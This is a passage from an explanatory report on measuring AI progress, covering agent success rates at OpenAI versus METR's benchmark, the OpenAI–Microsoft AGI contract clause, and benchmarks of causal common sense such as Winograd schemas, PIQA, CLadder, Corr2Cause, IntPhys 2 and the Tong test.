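| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved quickly, but they still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models succeeded about half the time at work that would take a person a week.

Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. He estimates that agents reach that level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

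Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the area might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could therefore count as one hour at OpenAI. Adjusting for this would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam thinks much of the difference arises because real work is messy, while benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

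He also argues that the agents' abilities at work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark suggests. The evidence for this is weaker because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the progress.

Success at OpenAI also varied with the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run them. One researcher's job can include all of these tasks, so an average success rate would not show whether an agent could take over the whole job.

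OpenAI's researchers said people were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said an agent had suggested important ones. They are not neutral judges of their own usefulness, but their account agrees with METR's results on judgement.

### Why capable systems may have little economic effect

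Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that we cannot tell whether a system meets an economic definition of AGI without evidence that AI is replacing human labour. This requirement may be too strict. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a system could do that before any employer used it.

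Replacement can also be a misleading measure of how well a machine does a job. A company may replace its receptionist with a telephone menu because the menu costs almost nothing, even though it does the job much worse. A hospital may keep paying people for work that a machine does better, because the law requires a doctor's signature or because checking the machine takes too long.

An AI system could be excellent at coding and still have a modest effect on how much software reaches customers, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and that testing, design and decisions take the rest. If coding becomes four times as fast and nothing else changes, each release takes 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 70%, of the original time, so the team can make about 43% more releases.

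Profit is an even less direct measure of ability. A company's profits might stay flat even if AI made its staff much more productive, because competitors could adopt the same tools and cut their prices.

Cost also limits adoption. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest users, a tenth of the staff, used about $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. This suggests they find the agents very useful, although the question was hypothetical. A company with less valuable work to do might not find the same agents worth the price.

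### Profit as a criterion: OpenAI and Microsoft

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) explains that, for several years, a contract between the two companies meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened.

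In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, and the report was based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

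This threshold was based on what OpenAI owed its investors, so there is little reason to expect it to match a level of intelligence. The iPhone would have passed it. A generally intelligent system could fail it if several companies sold similar systems and competition kept prices low. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so the two companies could have disagreed about a profit forecast before OpenAI had earned the money.

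In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would use. A great deal depended on their decision:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
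- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 in any case, and would include models developed after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. An outside panel reduces this conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a criterion for AGI. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that an author's financial interest in a definition does not make it false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard.

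Both companies' leaders played down AGI while their contract depended on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki instead set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), published two months later, sets out new terms. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

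The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right about the payments and the exclusive licence, which no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI did not say what happened to Microsoft's rights to its confidential research methods, so that part of the October agreement could still be in force.

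The April payment terms were still in force in late October 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In the quarter that ended in September, Microsoft received $10 billion, almost 11% of its revenue, from its commercial agreements with OpenAI. It did not say how much came from the revenue share and how much from cloud services.

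## What is causal common sense, and how is it tested?

Causal common sense is the everyday understanding of what causes what. People use it to predict the effects of their actions, as when someone sawing off a branch sits on the side nearer the trunk. They also use it to judge what would have happened if something had been different, as when someone whose lamp goes out wonders whether it would have stayed on with a new bulb.

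Software agents need this understanding too. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis retell an example from TheAgentCompany, a test of AI agents on office work. An agent had to question a colleague on a chat platform. It could not find the right person, so it gave another user that person's name. Renaming a user does not change what that user knows. A work test would record only that the agent failed the task, whereas a test of causal common sense tries to measure the missing understanding directly.

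### Who makes it a condition of AGI

Davis, a computer scientist, and Marcus, a psychologist, have argued for years that AI needs common sense. Their 2015 article, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, begins with questions that sound silly, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. They argue that a machine needs this kind of knowledge to match people in language, vision and robotics. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, they call for machines that can reliably foresee and evaluate the consequences of their own actions.

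Marcus and Davis argue that a physics simulator like those in video games would not be enough to supply this ability, because simulation works well only when the task is prediction, the physical model is accurate, the geometric and physical details are known, and a precise answer is useful. People can often reason with much less information. For example, a person carrying a closed box of marbles knows that the marbles will stay inside without knowing how many there are or where each one is. Marcus and Davis think that general-purpose AI will mature only once researchers tackle this kind of reasoning directly.

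Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) argues more formally that a system that learns only statistical patterns cannot work out the effect of an action it has never encountered, such as banning cigarettes. Pearl contrasts the eagle's eye, which took millions of years to evolve, with eyeglasses and telescopes, which people built in little more than a thousand years. He thinks people could do this because they had a mental model of their surroundings and could change it in imagination. He concludes that a machine needs a model of reality to reach human-level intelligence.

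Song-Chun Zhu's group in Beijing also requires causal understanding for AGI. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) lists causality as one of five core domains of humanlike common sense, along with functionality, physics, intent and utility. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) adds that a generally intelligent agent needs a world model that reflects reality, and that people gain this knowledge of the world through trial and error as well as by reading. Zhu and other colleagues later used these ideas to propose an AGI test, the Tong test.

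All three groups treat causal common sense as necessary for AGI, but none claims it is sufficient. In contrast, a system with no common sense could still score above 90% on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. To answer a question at one level, a system needs information from that level or a higher one.

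| Level | Activity | Question about a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Association | seeing | How often do patients who take the drug recover? |
| Intervention | doing | How many patients would recover if everyone took it? |
| Counterfactual | imagining | Would a patient who took it and recovered have recovered without it? |

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

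| Patients | Took the drug | Recovered with it | Did not take it | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among both severely and mildly ill patients. At the level of association, however, it looks slightly harmful, because 58% of the patients who took it recovered, compared with 62% of those who did not. This overall comparison is misleading because most of the people who took the drug were severely ill to begin with.

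An intervention question is about what would happen if someone decided who takes the drug, as in a randomised trial. Pearl writes this as do(drug). If severity is the only thing that affects both taking the drug and recovering, the answer is the average of the two groups' recovery rates, weighted by the size of each group in the whole population:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = P(recovery | drug, severe) × P(severe) + P(recovery | drug, mild) × P(mild)

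This gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 70%. The same calculation without the drug gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 50%. Giving the drug to everyone would therefore lead to 200 more recoveries among the 1,000 patients than giving it to nobody.

The data alone do not justify this calculation. Suppose that the drug had been given at random, that it had made many patients severely ill, and that the researchers had recorded severity a week after treatment. The table could be the same, but the right comparison would be 58% against 62%, and the drug would do harm overall. Choosing between the two calculations requires knowing whether severity affects who takes the drug or the drug affects severity. This is why Pearl thinks a learner needs a causal model as well as data.

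The counterfactual question is harder still. Of every 100 severe patients who take the drug, 50 recover, and 30 of the 100 would have recovered without it. If the drug never prevents recovery, those 30 are among the 50, and the other 20 of the 50 (40%) would not have recovered without the drug.

Without that assumption, even a perfect trial would only show that the answer lies between 40% and 100%. The drug might cure 50 patients who would have stayed ill and also stop 30 others from recovering. The recovery rates would still be 50% with the drug and 30% without it, but every patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered because of it. The width of this range matters in court because, as Pearl notes, civil courts hold a defendant responsible if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action.

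Pearl's hierarchy strictly limits what anyone can learn by passive observation, however much data they have. But Pearl accepts that children learn about interventions by playing with objects, and that AI planners can learn by trying out their actions. Language models also train on text in which people report the results of experiments. The hierarchy therefore does not rule out that these systems can answer causal questions, and researchers have built several kinds of test to find out whether they can.

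### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so to tell who "they" are, a reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit.

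*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and turns it into a question with two possible answers. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the system has to identify what is too large. With "small" instead of "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A system that always chose the nearest noun would be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so over many items it would score about 50%.

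The schemas must also exclude two shortcuts. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is not allowed because pills cannot be pregnant. A sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" is not allowed either, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Kocijan and colleagues admit that these rules proved hard to apply. For example, it is unclear which collection of texts should be used to judge whether two words often appear together.

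Human readers should score close to 100%, according to Kocijan and colleagues, but this figure was a design expectation and had not been measured. The designers also wanted each sentence to be so natural that readers would not notice the ambiguity, but Kocijan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had checked this.

Good schemas were slow to write. Davis produced about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. WinoGrande, a much larger successor built on the same idea, has 44,000 training examples, according to *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022). The larger set covers more situations but also gives developers far more material to train on.

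The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving understanding. Systems scored above 90% in 2019, and Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, agreed that Hofstadter had been right. The schemas also vary in how much they depend on causal knowledge. An item about moving a sack of potatoes from under a bag of flour requires some idea of which object supports the other, while other items mainly require knowledge of manners or feelings.

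### Physical common sense: PIQA

Physical Interaction: Question Answering (PIQA) is a set of questions about how to do things with everyday objects. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether a system could learn physical common sense from text alone. They expected this to be difficult because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

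Each question gives a goal and two possible solutions. In one, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The first solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it. The second is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Only the first works, because releasing the bottle creates the suction that lifts the yolk. In another question, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into a tin can or a rubbish bag and tie it with a rubber band.

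Paid writers took ideas from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself projects, to help them think of unusual uses for objects. For each question, they wrote a goal, a working solution and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Bisk and colleagues then used an algorithm to remove questions that a model could answer from patterns in the wording. The finished set has more than 16,000 questions for training, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing.

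Bisk and colleagues measured the human score of 94.9% using only people who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test, and took the majority answer for each question. The result shows that careful people agree on the answers, but it is probably higher than an average adult working alone would score. Some of the remaining "mistakes" were correct answers that took a web search to verify.

PIQA comes close to testing interventions, since each solution is an action and the system must choose the one that works. But not every question has a physical answer. For example, both solutions for keeping the clocks in a house accurate might work, and the right answer is the more convenient one. A system could also answer the egg question by recalling a description of the trick, without working out what suction does.

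### Formal causal questions: CLadder and Corr2Cause

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) criticises early common-sense tests for confusing causal knowledge with causal reasoning. Knowing that a hot stove burns is causal knowledge. A person who works out the drug's effect from the table above is using causal reasoning, and needs no prior knowledge of the drug. CLadder and Corr2Cause are designed to test causal reasoning on its own.

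CLadder, released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. It chooses a causal diagram, a type of question and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer and puts the problem into words. In this format, the drug example would first state that severity affects both taking the drug and recovery, and that the drug affects recovery. It would then give the probabilities and ask whether taking the drug increases the chance of recovery. The right answer is yes. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a system has to extract the causal structure from the text and apply the rules of causal inference to it.

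The ten types of question include ones about the average effect of a treatment, the part of an effect that works through an intermediate step, and simple counterfactuals. Some sets replace ordinary nouns with nonsense words or contain causal relationships that contradict common sense, so a system cannot rely on what it has read about the real world. The original release included 41,748 sample questions.

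A generator can produce new questions on demand, which prevents a system from memorising the answers. But the questions all come from the same templates, which can contain shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues found that in questions about average treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. A good question would be more like the drug example, where comparing 58% with 62% gives the wrong answer.

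Corr2Cause tests whether an AI system can identify when correlations are enough to establish a cause. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the test in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each premise lists the correlations among two to six variables with no hidden causes, and the AI system has to determine whether a causal claim must be true.

For example, suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Then A directly causes C. If C caused both A and B, or came between them in a chain, A and B would also correlate. The only possibility left is that A and B both cause C, just as a car's battery and fuel level both affect whether it starts.

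Now suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent once the value of C is known. Then A might cause C and C cause B, the chain might run the other way, or C might cause both. All three diagrams fit the correlations. Jin and colleagues mark a claim as valid only if it is true in every diagram that fits, so the claim that A directly causes C is invalid.

The dataset contains 207,972 items generated in this way, and only 18.57% of the claims are valid. A system that always answered "invalid" would be right about 81% of the time on the full set, so accuracy alone can make a useless system look good.

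Both tests score a system against a calculated answer, which doesn't show how well people would do. Most adults have plenty of causal common sense but would probably struggle with a six-variable problem from Corr2Cause, so failing one is poor evidence that a machine falls below the human level.

People also make systematic mistakes on simpler problems. If a flat battery and an empty fuel tank are independent, learning that the battery is flat doesn't change the chance that the tank is empty. Yet Dettki, Lake and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) that people and four language models all tended to treat such independent causes as related. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people scored fairly low on everyday causal problems in which changing one word reversed the right answer, and their errors resembled those of language models. *Synergizing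 Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) reports a human average of only 69.6% on the causal judgement questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models.

Human-level causal reasoning is a different standard from correct causal reasoning, because a system that answered as people do would sometimes be wrong.

### Videos of possible and impossible events: IntPhys 2

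Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them events that could not really happen, such as a toy passing through a wall. If infants look longer at these events, researchers infer that they are surprised. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI systems. The system watches 1,416 computer-generated videos, each about ten seconds long, and has to tell the possible events from the impossible ones.

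The videos cover four principles:

- Permanence: objects continue to exist when out of sight.
- Immutability: objects keep their shape and structure.
- Continuity: objects move smoothly through space and time.
- Solidity: objects cannot pass through one another.

Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. The ball should change direction if it hits a brick and roll straight on if there is no brick. Two versions show these outcomes, and the other two swap them, which makes them impossible. Each movement therefore appears in both a possible and an impossible version, so a system cannot succeed by learning that one kind of movement looks odd. In many scenes, an object or a turn of the camera hides the crucial moment, so the system also has to remember what it saw.

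For the human baseline, people first watched ten videos of possible events to get used to the animation, then rated others from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people judged each video. The majority verdict was right for 96.44% of the main set and 92.44% of a harder set whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private. As with PIQA, the majority vote raises the score. If the three people's mistakes were independent, one person alone would score about 89% on the main set and about 83% on the harder set.

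The comparison between people and language models is slightly uneven, because Bordes and colleagues gave the models more detailed instructions and reported the best of several runs on the main set. Both choices favour the models, so they cannot explain why the models of 2025 did much worse than people.

IntPhys 2 tests expectations about objects without relying on language. An infant or an animal could in principle take a similar test, but neither could answer PIQA's questions. However, the system being tested only watches videos and never has to decide, for example, where to put a brick to stop a ball, which is the kind of decision that matters for a robot.

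### The Tong test

Levesque later argued for a broader approach than his schemas. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) holds that common sense belongs to a whole cognitive system with a history, goals and drives, and that researchers should not study it only through isolated examples. The Tong test, named after the Chinese character for "general", comes closer to this view than question sets do.

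*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing an AI agent with a simulated or physical body in an environment where it can move around, handle objects and interact with people. The prototype is a virtual 3D world that human participants can enter through virtual reality. Peng, Han and colleagues argue that an AGI must have five features: the ability to do an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to set its own tasks, values that match people's, causal understanding, and a body.

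The simulator defines a task by a starting state and a target state, such as an empty cup and a full one. It can generate unlimited new tasks by varying the objects, layouts and people. Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed number of tasks could make a system general, because if N tasks are not enough, neither are N + 1. But the same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. A stronger reason for generating tasks is that developers cannot train a system on scenes that do not exist yet. Peng and colleagues accept that testers can use only a finite sample of tasks.

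They score five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), each on five levels based partly on the milestones of child development. A system's level in each ability is the level of the hardest tasks it can complete. Values also have five levels, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Each system therefore gets six scores, one for each ability and one for values. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values.

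Causal understanding connects an agent's values to its behaviour. In Peng and colleagues' example, a hungry monkey wants bananas two metres up. It cannot jump that high, so it climbs the tree. Hunger gives the monkey its goal, and it chooses a plan using what it knows about the effects of its actions. Peng and colleagues object that most existing tests examine causal reasoning only through written questions. But their profile has no separate score for causal understanding, which presumably falls under cognition and reasoning. A system with weak causal understanding might still score well there because of its other reasoning skills.

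The agent must also set its own tasks, which is a more unusual requirement. Testers put it in a scene without telling it what to do. The scene might include a cup at the edge of a table, a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside spilled coffee. According to Peng and colleagues, an agent that moves the cup away from the edge shows that it values safety.

The result is harder to interpret when the agent leaves the cup alone. It may not have seen the cup, may not have known that it could fall, or may not have cared. Testers could separate these explanations by telling the agent to prevent an accident in a similar room. If it then moved the cup, it could see the cup and knew that it might fall, and lacked only the initiative to act. Such an agent is not necessarily less intelligent, because a very capable assistant might be designed to wait for instructions.

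Peng and colleagues describe the environment, the levels and some components that they had already built, but they do not give a full list of tasks, a pass mark or scores for any system. *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a commentary written soon after the paper first appeared online, also concludes that the paper does not quite set out an operational test. According to ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a conference talk, Zhu's institute has also developed TongTong, a simulated little girl who learns continuously in a virtual world and acts on her own desires and goals. This agent is built on the same ideas as the test, but its development is not a test result.

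In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Goertzel said that standard environments like this are useful for trying out systems in development, but that researchers should not treat them as precise instruments, because general intelligence is not a well-defined quantity like temperature. Also, if a system lacks a required ability, such as vision, the platform supplies a built-in model for it. A language model could then fail to save the cup because the built-in vision model did not detect it.

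## Do correct causal answers show that a system has a causal model?

A causal model represents which things affect which, and how strongly, accurately enough to predict the effects of an action. Tests of causal common sense record only answers or choices, so testers have to infer whether a causal model produced them. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Memorising a series of turns would not have let them do this, so the shortcuts were evidence that the rats had a map of the maze.

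Researchers still disagree about whether language models have anything similar, usually called a "world model". This is a learned model of how an environment behaves, which a system can use to predict the results of actions before taking them. To find one, testers need questions that, like Tolman's shortcuts, a system cannot solve by repeating what it has seen before.

### How systems beat the Winograd schemas

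The Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, turned out to be a poor test of whether a system has a causal model. No system did much better than chance in a 2016 contest. According to Kocijan and colleagues, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. The best systems were large language models that developers had trained further on similar pronoun problems. Ed Hovy had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the schemas, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to score well above chance.

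The schemas draw on knowledge of containers, sight lines, college fees and manners. Their designers believed that a system able to reason with all this would also know a great deal else and could learn the rest. That would be a safe inference about a person, who learns about suitcases from more than pronoun puzzles, but not about a system trained on such puzzles. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence.

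In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that systems should also have to explain why they chose a particular referent for a pronoun. This requirement would have caught some of the 2019 systems. It is a weaker safeguard now because language models write fluent explanations, which they may also have learned from text.

### The "causal parrots" dispute

The same doubt arose about language models and cause-effect pairs. Given a pair such as altitude and air temperature, a system has to choose which affects the other. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and co-authors reported that language models were highly accurate on known pairs.

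Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, replied that language models cannot be causal, and tried to explain why they sometimes seem to be. Text about the world contains causal facts, such as a sentence stating that altitude affects temperature. A model that learns correlations between words can therefore learn correct causal statements and repeat them like a parrot, without being able to work out a causal relationship itself. In their experiments, the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

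Results on Corr2Cause, a test of judging whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations, seemed to support this view. The variables have no familiar meaning, so a system has no facts to repeat, and the language models of 2023 scored near chance. But Corr2Cause is also much harder than choosing between altitude and temperature, so the lower scores could be due to the test's difficulty as much as to the lack of facts to recall.

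People also learn most of what they know about causes by repeating facts from others. Few have done an experiment on smoking and cancer, but people can still use what they have read to predict, for example, whether a ban on smoking in pubs would help bar staff. The parrot hypothesis is most interesting as a prediction that language models will fail when they have to combine known facts in a new situation.

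### Reasoning models on CLadder

CLadder, which generates yes-or-no causal questions with calculated answers, can test this prediction. Clarke and colleagues used it to generate 9,866 questions and gave them to models released over several years. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

GPT-5.5 did equally well on CLadder's original sets with nonsense words (94.1%) and with causal relationships that contradict common sense (95.2%). A system that only repeated facts about the real world would do badly on the second set, so these results count against the simplest form of the parrot hypothesis.

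A system could still have learned the format of the questions instead of facts about their content. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, whether it contains certain words and whether the first probability is larger than the second. The random forest scored 87%, even though it cannot represent the causal diagram. The table shows some of the results by type of question.

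| System | All questions | Average effect of a treatment | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 84.4% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

Language models could have learned such patterns in training. CLadder's data has been public since 2023, and many websites host copies. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably never seen the data. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, above 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest improved about as fast as the largest, as one would expect if they were learning surface patterns instead of a difficult kind of reasoning.

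They also removed information that a causal reasoner should need. Leaving out the background conditions, the causal diagram or both lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues expected scores of 50% without the probabilities, but this is too strict. Some answers depend only on the diagram. If a car's battery and fuel level are independent causes of whether it starts, changing the battery cannot change the fuel level, whatever the probabilities are. Many questions are also about familiar things, so a model could fill in a missing relationship from general knowledge, as a person might. Their experiment still shows that a model can score highly on CLadder without doing the intended calculation.

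The table also contains some evidence that the models did not rely mainly on shortcuts. Some CLadder questions test collider bias, a false association that appears when one looks only at cases with a particular common effect. The wording of these questions alone determines the right answer, which is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects the other. The random forest got them all right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only about 70%, so it had apparently not learned one of the easiest patterns in the data. The random forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, in which each effect follows from its causes with certainty, so its surface features cannot explain why two reasoning models scored above 93% on them.

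Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely exploiting superficial patterns. The evidence shows that they could be, so a CLadder score is not proof of causal reasoning. It is less clear that such patterns account for most of what the newest models do.

### Harder questions about what would have happened

A system that can reason about causes in general should do well on other tests of that ability. Clarke and colleagues tried the models on CounterBench, a separate set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with reasoning, far below its results on CLadder. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), CounterBench's creators had also found near-random performance with earlier models.

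It is unclear whether this is a failure to generalise. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests must share some surface patterns. If the language models had relied on those patterns to do well on CLadder, they should have scored above chance on CounterBench too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also got nearly the same score, which is odd for models of very different ability. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and something about the prompt or the questions may have affected all the models alike. Human scores on the same questions would help to settle this.

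*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) makes failures easier to interpret by pairing each counterfactual question about a piece of code with a question about an intervention on the same code. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and returned 7 when the input was 3. To work out what it would have returned for an input of 5, a system first has to infer that the hidden number was 4, then add it to 5 to get 9. In the paired question, the system is given the hidden number and only has to run the program.

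The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the interventions but scored less than half on the counterfactuals. They could evidently read the code and predict the effect of a change, so they probably struggled to work backwards from the result to the hidden number. An unpaired test could not have separated these steps. Both models are from 2025, so the leading systems of late 2026 may score differently.

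A program can rarely calculate the answer to a question about society or everyday life. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended what-if questions about changes with long chains of consequences. It scored answers on whether they covered the important consequences and whether the causal steps leading to them made sense. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect. The models did better on science and technology, where mechanisms are more stable than in other fields. Textbooks also describe those mechanisms in detail, so recall may have helped.

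### Physical events in images and video

Tests with pictures remove some of the help that a written description gives. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) gave 14 models still images and asked them to identify causal relations, predict consequences, diagnose causes and predict the results of interventions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.3% at identifying relations, both with and without added constraints. Its score for predicting the results of interventions fell from 94.2% without the constraints to 76.6% with them.

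Poor vision probably does not explain the drop, since the model identified relations in the images as well as before. It more likely struggled to apply what it saw under unusual conditions. Before the drop, the model was surprisingly better at predicting interventions than at identifying the relations they depend on. The two types of question may differ in difficulty, but the model may also have answered some of the ordinary questions from general knowledge, without needing the picture.

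Video is harder because the system also has to follow objects over time. This may help explain why 2025 models did so much worse than people at telling possible events from impossible ones in IntPhys 2. A system that cannot tell when a ball has passed through a wall would be bad at predicting the effects of a robot's next movement. But a system that understands solid objects could also score low if it missed the moment when the ball met the wall.

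### What a reliable agent must have learned

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that certain kinds of success are impossible without a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a reward. The agent's regret is the amount of expected reward it loses by not making the best decision:

regret = expected reward of the best policy − expected reward of the agent's policy

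"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The smaller the regret, the more accurate the model, and an agent with no regret must have an exact one.

A simplified example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent makes even-money bets on whether a car will start. Testers tell it that, with probability q, they will rig the car so that it starts whatever its condition. If p is the chance that the car would start without their help, its overall chance of starting is q + (1 − q)p. An agent that bets optimally will switch from "no" to "yes" when that chance passes 50%. If it switches at q = 20%, p must be 37.5%.

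The testers then fit a new battery and repeat the experiment. The agent now bets "yes" immediately, so they rig the car to fail with probability q instead. If the agent switches to "no" at q = 37.5%, the car's chance of starting with a new battery must be 80%, because 0.625 × 0.8 is 0.5. The testers can infer from the bets that a new battery raises the chance of starting from 37.5% to 80%, without asking the agent about causes.

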